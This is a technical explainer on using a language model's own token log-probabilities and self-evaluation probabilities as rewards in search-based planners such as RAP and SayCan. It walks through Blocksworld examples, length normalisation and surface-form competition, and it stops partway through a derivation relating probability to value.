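# Using a language model's own log-probabilities as planning rewards: how likely an action is, and whether the model says it is good

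## How a language model plans by search, and where its scores come from

A large language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. People mostly use such models to write, by having them repeatedly pick a likely piece and append it. A planner uses the same model to search for a way to reach a goal. It lays out several possible next steps, scores each one, follows the promising ones further, and turns back when a line of steps leads nowhere. The scores can come from the language model itself.

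Two scores of this kind are common. The intuition score is the log-probability the model gives to the text of a candidate step, which reflects how likely the model is to write that step next. The self-evaluation score is the probability that the model, when asked whether the step is good, answers with a word of approval such as "Yes" or "good". Neither score requires further training or an outside checker, but neither measures exactly whether a step leads to the goal, which is what a planner needs.

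*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) offers both scores as rewards in one planning framework. Most of the terms below, and the example, come from its planner.

### From tokens to texts

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function, the softmax, turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a longer text follows by the chain rule. If c is the context and the text a consists of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, then

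p(a | c) = p(a₁ | c) × p(a₂ | c, a₁) × … × p(aₙ | c, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Products of many fractions soon become very small, so in practice people add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities:

log p(a | c) = log p(a₁ | c) + log p(a₂ | c, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | c, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The result is zero for a text the model is certain of, and negative for everything else.

Suppose the model gives the four words of "unstack the yellow block" the invented probabilities 0.7, 0.98, 0.6 and 0.99, treating each word as one token for simplicity. The probability of the whole text is their product, about 0.41, and its log-probability is −0.90. If "red" has a probability of 0.4 in place of "yellow" and the other probabilities stay the same, "unstack the red block" has a probability of 0.27 and a log-probability of −1.30.

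A language model can score a text without generating it. A program supplies the finished text, and a single pass of the model returns the probability of every token in it. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) describes planners that append a verdict such as "good" to a description of a step and read the verdict's log-probability, summing over tokens if it is longer than one. This gives the self-evaluation score. The intuition score is computed the same way, but with a different prompt and from the log-probability of the step itself.

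### A small planning problem

Blocksworld is a planning test in which a single hand must move blocks into a required arrangement. The hand must be empty to lift a block, and the block must have nothing on top of it. Lifting a block from the table is called "pick up", and lifting it from another block is called "unstack". The hand can then place the block on the table ("put down") or on another block that has nothing on it ("stack").

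One example problem in the prompt that Hao and colleagues wrote for their planner has four blocks. The red block is on the blue block, the yellow block is on the orange block, and the blue and orange blocks are on the table. The goal is to have the orange block on the red block. The shortest solution takes four moves: unstack yellow from orange, put yellow down, pick up orange, and stack orange on red.

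A state is the situation a plan has reached, here a list of where each block is and what the hand holds. An action is a step the planner could take from that state. At the start only two actions are legal, unstacking yellow and unstacking red, because the other two blocks have something on top. A world model is anything that predicts the next state after an action. Given "unstack the yellow block", it should predict that the hand holds yellow and that the top of orange is free.

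A reward is the number that the search gives to one step and adds up or averages along a plan. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a reward in reinforcement learning, which training uses to change the model's parameters permanently. A search reward guides the work on one problem without changing the model.

Value, unlike reward, measures how well things can be expected to go from a state or after an action. If the reward is the number of goal conditions a step fulfils, unstacking yellow earns nothing, since orange is not yet on red, and unstacking red also earns nothing. But the goal is three moves away once yellow is in the hand, and at least five away once red is. The two actions therefore differ in value, but a planner that looked only one step ahead could not tell them apart because their rewards are equal.

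A prior is a score that decides which actions the search tries first but does not count towards a plan's total. The invented probabilities above (0.41 for yellow, 0.27 for red) would be priors if the program used them only to decide to try yellow first, but rewards if it added their logarithms to each plan's total.

### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

A person can work through this problem on paper because each turn allows only two or three legal moves. The number of possibilities grows quickly in longer problems. Hao and colleagues estimate that their six-step problems have a search space of up to 5⁶, or 15,625, possibilities, which is far too many to try when every step requires several calls to a language model.

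Monte Carlo tree search is a method for making good use of a limited number of tries. It keeps a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action, and for every action it stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward after taking action a in state s. It repeats a round of four phases until it reaches a set number of rounds, which was ten or twenty when Hao and colleagues used it in Blocksworld.

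The round opens with selection. The program walks down from the starting state through the part of the tree it has already built, and at each state takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w × √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

This is the UCT formula, short for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees. N(s) is the number of earlier visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of those visits in which the search took action a, and w is a weight that the designer sets. The left-hand term favours actions that have done well, while the right-hand term adds a bonus for actions that the search has tried less often.

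Suppose w is 1 and the search has visited the starting state four times, taking yellow three times, with an estimate of 0.5, and red once, with an estimate of 0.3. Yellow's total is 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18 and red's is 0.3 + 1.18 = 1.48, so the search takes red next even though red has the lower estimate. If that round lowers red's estimate to 0.2, the totals become 1.23 for yellow and 1.10 for red, and the search returns to yellow.

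The formula would divide by zero for an action that has not been visited. Hao and colleagues therefore fill in the missing estimate with a score from the language model that takes little compute, such as the self-evaluation score, which serves as a prior. They do this instead of trying every action once because the search has so few rounds.

When selection reaches a node with no children, expansion adds the next layer of the tree. In Blocksworld, a program can list every legal move, but tasks such as math word problems have no such list, so the planner samples a few candidate steps from the language model. The world model then predicts the state each candidate leads to.

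Simulation estimates how promising the new node is by continuing from it until reaching the goal or a step limit. In the textbook version, the moves are random. Hao and colleagues instead generate several candidates at every step and take the one with the largest immediate reward, leaving out the parts of the reward that take a lot of computation.

Back-propagation moves up the tree and updates Q for each action on the path by combining the rewards that came after that action. The designer chooses how to combine them. In their mathematical and logical tasks, Hao and colleagues average the rewards over the remaining steps, so that a long chain of reasoning doesn't score higher just because it has more steps, and set Q to the highest average found so far.

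After the last round, the planner chooses a plan. It can take the action with the highest Q at each step from the root, follow the path to the most visited leaf, or return the path from the round with the highest reward. Hao and colleagues found that the highest-reward path often gave the best results.

The search uses scores to compare untried actions, choose the next move during simulation, pass rewards back up the tree, and select the final plan. In tasks where the model proposes the candidates, its probabilities also determine which steps enter the tree, so the search cannot select a good step that the model never proposed, however it scores the others.

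Beam search is a simpler alternative. It extends each of a small set of partial plans by one step, scores the results, keeps the highest-scoring few and repeats. It never goes back to a plan it has dropped, so one bad early score can make it miss the solution.

### One model in three roles

Hao and colleagues' planner, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), uses the same language model in three roles, with different prompts. As the agent, the model proposes actions, or at least assigns probabilities to them. As the world model, it predicts what each action changes. As the judge, it helps score the step. Most of their experiments used LLaMA-33B, a 2023 model, without additional training.

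States and actions differ by task. In Blocksworld, the world model predicts what changes from a prompt describing the state and the move. The planner then adds the new conditions to the state and removes those that no longer hold. In mathematical word problems, the state is the set of quantities worked out so far, an action is a new sub-question, and the world model predicts the next state by answering it. In logical puzzles, the state is the fact under consideration, and an action is choosing a rule to apply to it.

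RAP plans entirely within the model's own predictions, with no real blocks or simulator to correct them. If the world model mispredicts the result of a move, every later score on that branch applies to a state that would not have occurred. In Blocksworld, when RAP scores a later action, it shows the model only the current state and not the moves that led to it. Scoring the last moves of a long plan is therefore like scoring a short problem, which is easier.

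Hao and colleagues list four kinds of reward.

The likelihood of the action is the log-probability of its text, given the current state and a prompt with solved examples. They write that this score reflects the model's "intuition", which is also the score's name in LLM Reasoners, the software library that the same group later released.

The confidence of the state measures agreement among sampled answers. The planner has the world model answer the same sub-question several times and uses the share of the most frequent answer as the reward. If seven out of ten answers are 42, the reward is 0.7. Each sample requires a separate model call, so RAP leaves this reward out during simulation.

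Self-evaluation means asking the model a question, such as "Is this reasoning step correct?", and using the probability that its next word is "Yes" as the score. The rationale is that recognising an error is sometimes easier than avoiding it, though this may not be true of language models.

Task-specific heuristics are rewards based on what else the designer knows about the task. For Blocksworld, RAP compares the predicted state with the goal and gives a reward that grows with the number of goal conditions met, plus a very large reward when all of them are met.

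RAP uses only some of the four rewards for each type of task. Its main Blocksworld experiments combined action likelihood with the goal-counting heuristic, its math experiments combined self-evaluation with agreement among answers, and its logic experiments relied on self-evaluation. The Blocksworld planner did far better than the same model writing out a plan in one go, but because the planner used several rewards, that result alone does not show how much either of the model's own scores contributed.

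### Other planners in the same terms

RAP looks like a complicated departure from ordinary prompting. It is less of one than it seems. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *New Evaluation, Library, and Analysis of Step-by-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models*, the paper that presents LLM Reasoners, describe a whole family of methods as attempts to find the sequence of actions with the largest total reward,

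r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

and argue that the methods differ in just three components: the reward, the world model and the search algorithm.

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, fits the scheme as a greedy search without backtracking. The state is the list of steps so far, the implicit reward is the likelihood of the next step, and the search always takes the most likely step. (Programs usually choose the most likely token one at a time, which may not produce the most likely whole step.) Tree of Thoughts, another method from 2023, keeps several partial solutions and has the model assess them. It searches either breadth-first, level by level, or depth-first, following one partial solution until it fails.

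| Method | Reward | World model | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | Likelihood of the next step | Appends the step to the text | Greedy |
| Tree of Thoughts | Self-evaluation | Appends the step to the text | Breadth-first or depth-first |
| RAP | Likelihood, self-evaluation and others | Language model predicts the new state | Monte Carlo tree search |

If the only reward is the intuition score, which is the log-probability of each step given everything before it, then a plan's total reward is the log-probability of the whole plan, because logarithms turn products into sums. The search therefore looks for the plan that the model is most likely to write. It may find a more likely plan than greedy decoding does, but it improves on chain-of-thought only to the extent that more likely plans are better.

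Recent surveys divide these systems into much the same parts. Wei and colleagues (August 2026) list the search mechanism, the estimation of reward or value, and the transition dynamics, another name for the world model. They also distinguish systems that train a separate model to judge steps or finished answers from those that use the same model to propose and evaluate. They place RAP in the second group, under the heading of self-evaluation.

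That heading is too broad for comparing the two scores, since both come from the proposing model. Li's finer classification separates evaluators by the output the planner reads: a verdict the model writes out, the probability of a verdict, the probability of the proposed step itself, or the agreement among repeated samples. RAP falls into several of these classes. The classification puts the intuition score and the self-evaluation score in different classes, and either score can fail without the other failing.

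### Two ways for a score to be good

A score is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80 per cent of the steps it rates at 0.8 are right. Its discrimination is how often it ranks a correct candidate above a wrong one, regardless of the scores' exact values. A score can be good on either measure without being good on the other.

Take four candidate steps, of which A and B are correct and C and D are wrong, and two scores for them.

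| Step | Correct? | Flat score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| B | Yes | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| C | No | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| D | No | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated on these items because it rates all four steps at 0.5 and half of them are correct. But it can't be used to choose among them, since every comparison is a tie. The low score discriminates perfectly, ranking the correct step higher in all four pairings of a correct step with a wrong one. It is badly calibrated, though, because it averages 0.025 when half the steps are correct.

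A beam search that keeps two of the four steps needs only discrimination. It keeps A and B with the low score, but has to choose at random with the flat score. But a depth-first search that pursues any step scoring above 0.3 rejects all four steps with the low score, including the correct ones. With the flat score, it accepts whichever step comes first.

Monte Carlo tree search also depends on the size of the numbers, because the UCT formula adds the estimate to a bonus. In the worked example above, the bonuses were around 1, so differences of 0.01 or 0.03 between candidates would have little effect, and the search would spread its visits almost evenly. If the program takes logarithms of the low score, the four steps keep their order, but the gap between A and D grows from 0.03 to about 1.4, which is large enough to matter next to the bonus. The search then behaves quite differently, even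 though discrimination has not changed. A designer can correct the scale by adjusting the weight w or rescaling the score, but rescaling cannot correct a wrong order.

Calibration also applies more naturally to the probability of "Yes" than to the intuition score, which is the probability of a piece of text. "Yes" answers a question about correctness, so one can check whether steps with a "Yes" probability of 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time. Steps with a text probability of 0.4 need not be right 40 per cent of the time, partly because several good steps may have to share the probability. The fair test of the intuition score is whether better candidates in the same state tend to score higher.

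If the scores do not track correctness, more searching does not solve the problem. Wei and colleagues list a weak correlation between score and correctness as one of the conditions under which tree search can do harm. Each additional round gives the search another chance to find a wrong plan that scores well, so accuracy can fall as the search budget grows.

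## Scoring an action by its log-probability

If an action's text consists of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, its intuition score is

log p(a₁ | prompt, state) + log p(a₂ | prompt, state, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | prompt, state, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

where the prompt includes the goal. The arithmetic is the same as for any other text. Most of what can go wrong comes from the context to the right of the bar and from the way the action is worded.

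The Blocksworld prompt that Hao and colleagues use begins with the four kinds of move and the rules for making them. Four solved problems follow, each with a starting state, a goal and a plan with one move per line. The current problem comes last, in the same layout, and stops where the first line of its plan should begin. A program lists the legal moves, appends each one separately to this prompt, and reads the log-probabilities of the appended tokens.

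The program scores only legal moves, so it cannot choose an illegal one. Hao and colleagues use the same prompt for scoring as for chain-of-thought planning, so the score measures how likely the model is to write that move on its own. The program must score each legal move separately, but the moves share one long prompt, which it can process just once if it stores the intermediate results.

### Longer actions score lower

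In an example problem with three blocks, red is alone on the table, yellow is on orange, the hand is empty, and the goal is to have orange on red. The right first move is to unstack yellow, which starts a four-move plan. The only other legal move, picking up red, makes the plan two moves longer. The scores below are invented.

| Action | Words | Sum | Mean per word | Share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
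| Pick up the red block | 5 | −2.0 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Unstack the yellow block from on top of the orange block | 11 | −2.4 | −0.22 | 0.40 |

Picking up red ranks first by the sum, but unstacking yellow ranks first by the mean per word. The sum puts long texts at a disadvantage because no token has a probability above one, so an extra token can never raise the total. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a cooking game, where "pick up the tomato" is the best action in the situation but has more tokens than "serve the dish".

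The usual remedy is to divide by length, which can be counted in tokens or in words. Tan and colleagues compare the two and find that dividing by tokens corrects too much. Their model splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". The first piece usually gets a probability between 0 and 20 per cent, and the second then gets 90 to 99 per cent because hardly any other continuation makes sense. With probabilities of 0.10 and 0.95, "chop" has a mean log-probability of −1.18 per token, while a one-token verb with a probability of 0.20 has a mean of −1.61. The one-token verb scores lower even though the model is about twice as likely to write it, only because the tokenizer didn't split it. Tan and colleagues therefore divide by the number of words.

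Whole words can be just as predictable. Suppose that "unstack the yellow block" accounts for −2.2 of the −2.4 in the table. The remaining seven words, "from on top of the orange block", add only −0.2, because yellow is on orange and the solved examples always finish the sentence this way. If the program used only the first four words, the mean would be −2.2 divided by four, or −0.55, and picking up red would come first again, even though the move and the model's uncertainty about it are the same. So the mean gave the right answer in the table partly by luck, because the seven predictable words brought it closer to zero.

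The last column of the table divides each action's probability by the total for both. The sums of −2.0 and −2.4 correspond to probabilities of 0.135 and 0.091, which become 0.60 and 0.40. This normalising never changes the order of the actions in one state, since all are divided by the same total. Tan and colleagues apply it to the mean per word, which gives 0.45 and 0.55 for these two actions.

Normalising does change how actions from different states compare. In one state a model might give each of two legal moves a probability of 0.45. In another it might give each of them 0.01, with the rest of the probability on texts that are not legal moves at all. After normalising, all four moves have 0.5. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, warn about a version of this. Their planner samples a few candidate steps in each state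 and always extends the partial plan with the lowest value of

number of steps ÷ product of the steps' probabilities

The search compares partial plans from all over the tree. If the program rescaled the probabilities in each handful of sampled steps to add up to one, a group of equally unlikely steps would look fairly likely, and the search would favour them. Because the program leaves the probabilities unscaled, Pendurkar and Sharon can prove a limit on how many states the search expands. For example, if the sampled tree contains a finished four-step plan with a probability of 0.05, the search expands at most 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80 states before it reaches a finished plan. The proof does not guarantee that the plan will be correct.

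A drawback of raw probabilities is that all the legal moves in a state can get low scores merely because the program's wording for them is unlikely under the model.

### One action, many wordings

A planner that scores actions by their log-probability is scoring particular descriptions of them. When an action has several good descriptions, they split its probability, so the score of any one can understate how likely the action is. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) calls these wordings "surface forms" and names the problem after their competition for a fixed total of probability. Its example is a multiple-choice question about what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub",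 which means nearly the same and is not on the list. As a result, "whirlpool bath" may get less probability than "puddle".

The same thing could happen in Blocksworld with "unstack the yellow block", "take yellow off orange", "lift the yellow block" and "remove the yellow block". Suppose a model gives each of these a probability of 0.15, and gives 0.30 to "pick up the red block", which has no alternative wording. The model is then twice as likely to move yellow as to move red. But the program scores only the first wording on the list, so it ranks red above yellow, 0.30 to 0.15.

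Taking the mean or normalising over the legal actions doesn't fix this, because the missing probability has gone to texts that the program never scores. Solved examples in the prompt should help by showing the model which wording to use, but they may not remove the problem entirely. Holtzman and colleagues put four examples in the prompt for CommonsenseQA, the test that the bath question comes from, and still got better results with a correction than without one.

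Their correction is to subtract the log-probability that the same text has without the question:

log p(text | question) − log p(text | neutral context)

The neutral context only sets up the kind of answer, such as the single word "because" when scoring reasons why a bar closed. The difference measures how much more likely the question makes the text, so it no longer penalizes wording that is rare everywhere. A planner could use the rules and solved examples as the neutral context, leaving out the current state and goal. If "pick up the red block" scored −3.0 there and unstacking yellow scored −5.0 (again invented numbers), the corrected scores would be 1.0 and 2.6, and unstacking yellow would rank first.

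Holtzman and colleagues compared the methods on sixteen multiple-choice test sets. With the largest GPT-3 model, a language model from 2020, subtraction came first or tied for first on ten of them. The exceptions are large, however. These are the percentages of correct answers for that model on three of the tests:

| Test | Sum | Mean per token | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
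| HellaSwag (how a passage goes on) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

HellaSwag's wrong options are machine-written and often odd, so the plain likelihood of a text is a useful clue, which subtraction removes. In ARC Easy, the right answers are often stock phrases, which subtraction penalizes for being common. Neither condition holds in Blocksworld, where every legal move is an equally well-formed sentence. That is some reason to expect subtraction to suit Blocksworld, though these tests covered question answering, not planning. Subtraction can also oddly favor very unlikely texts, since a move whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand scores higher than a move whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.9.

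To test whether competition between wordings was what held the plain score back, Holtzman and colleagues turned the questions round. Instead of scoring "it was 3 AM" after "the bar closed because", the model scored "the bar closed" after "it was 3 AM so". The scored text was then the same for every option, so no wording had an advantage. In the original order, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, although both are good answers. When turned round, both gave about −12. Across the whole test, however, turning the questions round raised the plain score's accuracy in only four of eight models, and in the largest one accuracy fell from 85.2 to 83.6 per cent. Competition is surely part of the explanation, but this experiment doesn't show that it is most of it. The self-evaluation score doesn't have this problem with the wording of actions, because it always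 uses the probability of the same word.

Holtzman and colleagues also suggest why dividing by length works as well as it does. Tokenizers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so the number of tokens in a text is a crude estimate of how unlikely the text is in general. Dividing by length therefore partly corrects for this general unlikelihood, which subtraction removes directly.

Small changes of wording can also change the score. Tan and colleagues found that leaving out the article, as in "pick up tomato", gives "tomato" an extremely low probability. They also found that nouns get a higher probability if they already appear in the prompt, and they recommend repeating the nouns of the actions one wants the model to choose. This is useful to a designer who knows the right action, but otherwise repeated nouns can raise the score of a wrong one. In the three-block problem, the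 goal mentions orange and red, but the first block to move is yellow, so repetition would push the scores towards the wrong move.

### SayCan, and what came after it in robotics

Robots chose their actions by log-probability before Hao and colleagues used it as a planning reward. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system for a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. Each of the robot's skills has a short description, such as "pick up the apple". Given an instruction, a language model (PaLM, with 540 billion parameters) scores every description as the next line of a numbered plan. The robot carries out the winning skill, the program adds its description to the plan, and the scoring repeats until "done" wins.

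PaLM receives the instruction and the steps so far, but no information about the kitchen. If someone asks for an apple, "pick up the apple" gets the same score whether the apple is in front of the robot, in another room or already in its hand. SayCan therefore multiplies the model's score by a second number:

p(skill's text | instruction, earlier steps) × p(skill succeeds | current state)

Ahn and colleagues derive the product from two assumptions. A skill that succeeds makes progress towards the instruction with a probability equal to the one the language model gives it, and a skill that fails makes no progress. In another invented example, the model gives "pick up the apple" 0.5 and "find an apple" 0.3, but no apple is in view, so their chances of success are 0.02 and 0.9. The products are 0.01 and 0.27, and the robot chooses "find an apple". Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,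 so SayCan adds a feasibility reward to the intuition score, and a skill with no chance of success ranks last however likely its text is.

The assumption about the first factor is the weaker of the two. It treats the probability of a text as the probability that the skill it describes is the right one, but the text's length and competing wordings can make these probabilities differ. Choosing a skill depends only on the relative sizes of the scores, which makes the assumption less demanding than it looks, though length and competing wordings distort relative sizes too.

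The second factor comes from reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when a skill succeeds and 0 when it doesn't. The resulting estimates are probabilities in theory, but Ahn and colleagues had to calibrate them by hand. For picking things up, they set values below 0.2 to 0 and values above 0.5 to 1, and rescaled the values in between. For putting things down, they always set the factor to 1, because the language model's text scores were enough to place that step after a pick-up. They set the factor for "done" to 0.1.

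SayCan produced plans for 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, and three people judged each plan, with two votes needed to pass. Its plans passed 84 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent without the second factor, the estimate of success. This estimate helped a great deal where the right step depended on the state of the kitchen. Of the eleven instructions that started from different situations, for example with the can already in the robot's hand, seven passed with the estimate and two without it. The estimate hardly helped where the difficulty lay in working out a long sequence. Of the fifteen long instructions, eleven passed with it and ten without it.

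Most failures on the long instructions came from stopping early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. This may be partly because a summed score favours short texts and "done" is very short, though Ahn and colleagues didn't test this. They found that the scores were sensitive to misspellings and to "a" in place of "an". If too many of the prompt's examples were about apples, the scores for apples went wrong.

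In Blocksworld, the program that lists the legal moves serves as SayCan's second factor, giving an exact 1 or 0 instead of an estimate. Such a list still leaves out some of what a model could learn from the environment. In Tan and colleagues' cooking game, for example, a cutting board holds only one item, and a language model may keep trying to put the lettuce on a board that already has a tomato on it. The researchers let the model act in the game and used reinforcement learning to adjust its probabilities for the available actions. The trained model did better than a SayCan-style planner with the second factor fixed at 1.

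Robotics now relies less on scoring a list of skills. The 2025 survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* credits SayCan with strong semantic reasoning but lists its high cost and the risk that its plans violate physical constraints. Later planners such as PaLM-E take camera images as well as text, so the language model itself receives the information that SayCan had to bring in from outside. Vision-language-action models output the robot's movements directly.

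Language models are also still used as controllers. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to a simulated housework contest. The entry is built around a vision-language-action model, but for fourteen tasks it uses an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026. The agent could solve some tasks that the trained policy could not. Such agents may choose among skills, write control code or direct a lower-level policy, and they can do this by generating text and calling tools, without a log-probability for every skill.

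### Short steps and near goals

Hao and colleagues expect the intuition score to be informative when a reasoning step is short and structured, but write that unimportant tokens may disturb it otherwise. A Blocksworld move is one of four verbs plus the names of one or two blocks, and the prompt fixes everything else, whereas a step in a mathematical word problem is a free-form sentence. "How much money does Ali give to his sister?" and "What sum does Ali's sister receive?" express the same step, but they differ in length, word frequency and how closely they follow the wording of the problem. The score reflects all these differences as well as whether this is the right quantity to work out next, which is the only part useful for planning.

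This condition covers the effects of both length and wording. It is also why results from Blocksworld may not carry over to tasks in which the model proposes steps in its own words. A designer can sometimes create the condition by making the model choose from a fixed list of steps, but the model then cannot propose a step that is not on the list.

Hao and colleagues remark that the score is typically informative when few steps remain and less reliable when the goal is far away. One plausible reason is that the last move nearly repeats the goal. If the goal is to have the orange block on top of the red block, then "stack the orange block on top of the red block" is easy to predict. The first move of a long plan may involve blocks that the goal doesn't mention.

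Their planner has two aids for this. The first hides the earlier moves from the model by restating the current state as a new problem. After two correct moves in the three-block example, all three blocks are on the table. The program then writes a new problem with this starting state and the same goal, and scores the next move as the first line of a new plan. Hao and colleagues note that this saves search rounds for the harder decisions near the start.

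The restated problem contains everything needed to plan, because the legal moves and the distance to the goal depend only on where the blocks are now. But it hides the earlier moves, so the score can't penalise returning to an earlier state. If the robot hand has just picked up the red block and put it down again, the restated problem is identical to the original, and picking up red gets the same score as before. Each move's log-probability also comes from a different prompt, so the sum over a plan is no longer the log-probability of one continuous text.

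The second aid, adaptive prompting, deals with a side effect of the first. As the search goes deeper, the restated problems get shorter, but the solved examples in the prompt stay the same length. Hao and colleagues noticed that models do worse when the examples and the problem differ in difficulty, so they shorten the examples too. They work out every intermediate state of the examples in advance. When the search is two moves deep, the program removes the first two moves from each example's plan and uses the resulting state as the example's starting state, so an example with six moves becomes one with four.

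They report that this improves the planner significantly, especially on harder problems. A related comparison supports the idea that it helps to match the examples to the test problem. Using Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, and ten search rounds, the planner solved 65 per cent of a larger Blocksworld set when the examples needed the same minimum number of moves as the test problem, and 51 per cent when they came from a random mix. On twelve-move problems the figures were 32 and 9 per cent. Matching by number of moves favours the planner, though, because in practice the length of the shortest plan isn't known before a plan is found.

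### Legal and illegal moves in fine-tuned planners

All of these planners use a program or a second score to keep out impossible actions. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) examined whether the log-probabilities could do this alone. They took Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and trained it further on written-out plans for Blocksworld and a simplified delivery task. They used three kinds of training plan: optimal or near-optimal plans, random walks, and random walks that never return to an earlier state. In a random walk, a program makes random legal moves, and the state it reaches becomes the goal.

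For each test problem, the model first wrote a plan. Emami and colleagues then stopped at a random step of that plan and listed every possible next action, legal or not. They appended each action to the plan up to that step and scored it by the mean log-probability of its tokens. The model passed a test only if every legal action scored higher than every illegal one.

| Training plans | Tests passed |
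|---|---|
| Random walks | about 81% |
| Random walks without returns | about 29% |
| Optimal plans | about 9% |

The models that did worst on this test, which were trained on optimal plans, still solved 99 to 100 per cent of new problems of the size seen in training when they wrote out only the moves. At each step they gave almost all the probability to the action they were about to write and almost none to any other, legal or illegal. Optimal plans, unlike random walks, contain no legal but pointless moves, so training on them doesn't teach a model to make such moves more likely than illegal ones. The test is also strict. Illegal actions often make up more than 90 per cent of the list and a single one in the wrong place means failure, so a model could rank most pairs correctly and still fail nearly every time.

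The models still contained information about legality. Emami and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to separate legal from illegal actions. The probes did this almost perfectly for all three kinds of training. A low log-probability is therefore poor evidence that a model does not represent an action as legal. The experiments did not test for a causal link, so it is unknown whether the models use this information when they plan.

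The good result for random walks did not hold on problems larger than those used in training, which had three to five blocks. On problems with six to ten blocks, the models trained on ordinary random walks could no longer separate legal from illegal actions by log-probability, and they reached none of the goals. The probes still worked. Models trained in the other two ways reached more than half of the goals on six-block problems and few or none on ten-block problems.

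These models wrote moves in a compact formal notation, so the figures may differ for plans in ordinary English. A planner that lists the legal moves doesn't need scores to reject illegal ones. It still needs them to rank the less likely moves sensibly, because the search tries those when the most likely move fails, but a model trained only on optimal plans gives all of them almost no probability.

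## Why a likely action need not be a valuable one

The argument for using the intuition score as a reward is roughly as follows. A language model learns from text that includes many plans by competent people, so it gives a high probability to what a competent planner would do next. Competent planners choose actions that lead to the goal, so a likely action is a good one.

Reinforcement learning distinguishes an action's value from the policy, which gives each action a probability in each state. A language model that continues a plan is a policy. Using its log-probabilities as rewards treats them as if they were values, which works only under certain conditions.

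One condition concerns the skill of the people who wrote the training text. If a model imitates them all accurately, its probability for an action is an average over the authors who might have written the text so far:

p(a | s) = Σ p(author | s) × p(a | author, s)

Suppose that 70 per cent of the writers a model imitates are beginners who always take action A, and the rest are experts who always take B. A model that imitates them perfectly gives A a probability of 0.7. Solved examples in the prompt can shift probability towards B, and the four correct plans in the Blocksworld prompt probably have some of this effect.

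A model's action probabilities also average over possible goals. Someone who takes flour from a cupboard may be baking bread or thickening a sauce. If the prompt doesn't make clear which, the most likely next action suits the more common goal. A planner's prompt does state a goal, but one like "make dinner for my parents" leaves out most of what matters.

Some actions are also common in plans generally but useless in the current one. "Preheat the oven" opens so many recipes that a model might give it a high probability even for a dish that needs no oven. Conversely, an unusual problem may require a step that hardly any written plan contains.

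Even if every author is an expert with the right goal, two equally good moves can have very different probabilities, because experts have habits. A slightly inferior move and a disastrous one can both have a probability near zero, because experts make neither. The models that Emami and colleagues trained on optimal plans behaved much like this.

### A puzzle that likelihood cannot solve

A model trained only on correct plans may still not learn to make the choice that matters. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues this with a simple path-finding puzzle called the star graph. Several paths lead out from a central node, and the model must write out the one that ends at a given goal. Only the first step takes foresight, because every later node has just one successor. During training the model is always given the correct earlier nodes, so it can predict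 each later node by looking up the next link, without learning how to choose the first step.

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the resulting model picks the first node at random and follows that path to its end. With five paths, it is right a fifth of the time. All five have about the same log-probability, so a search for the most likely plan can't find the right one, however long it runs. Their values differ greatly, though, because only one path reaches the goal.

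Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the shortcut with further training. REINFORCE and RPO, two methods that adjust the model's own probabilities, left accuracy at chance or below. The researchers' own method leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate estimate of value from the outcomes of finished paths. Using this estimate to reweight the model's choices brought accuracy close to 100 per cent.

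### The exact relation between probability and value

For models that have gone through a common kind of post-training, theory gives an exact relation between probability and value. The training rewards good outputs but charges a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it was before. In a single state, the training looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − β Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

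Q(a) is the value of action a, so the first sum is the policy's expected value. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is zero when they agree and grows as they differ more. β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

The probabilities must add up to one. The derivation in *Learning When to Think* (2026) handles this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, and sets the derivative for each action to zero:

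Q(a) − β [ log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0

Only Q(a) and the logarithm vary from one action to the next, so π(a)/π_ref(a) must be proportional to exp(Q(a)/β). With the state written in,

π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp( Q(s, a) / β ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms, and writing V(s) for β log Z(s), gives

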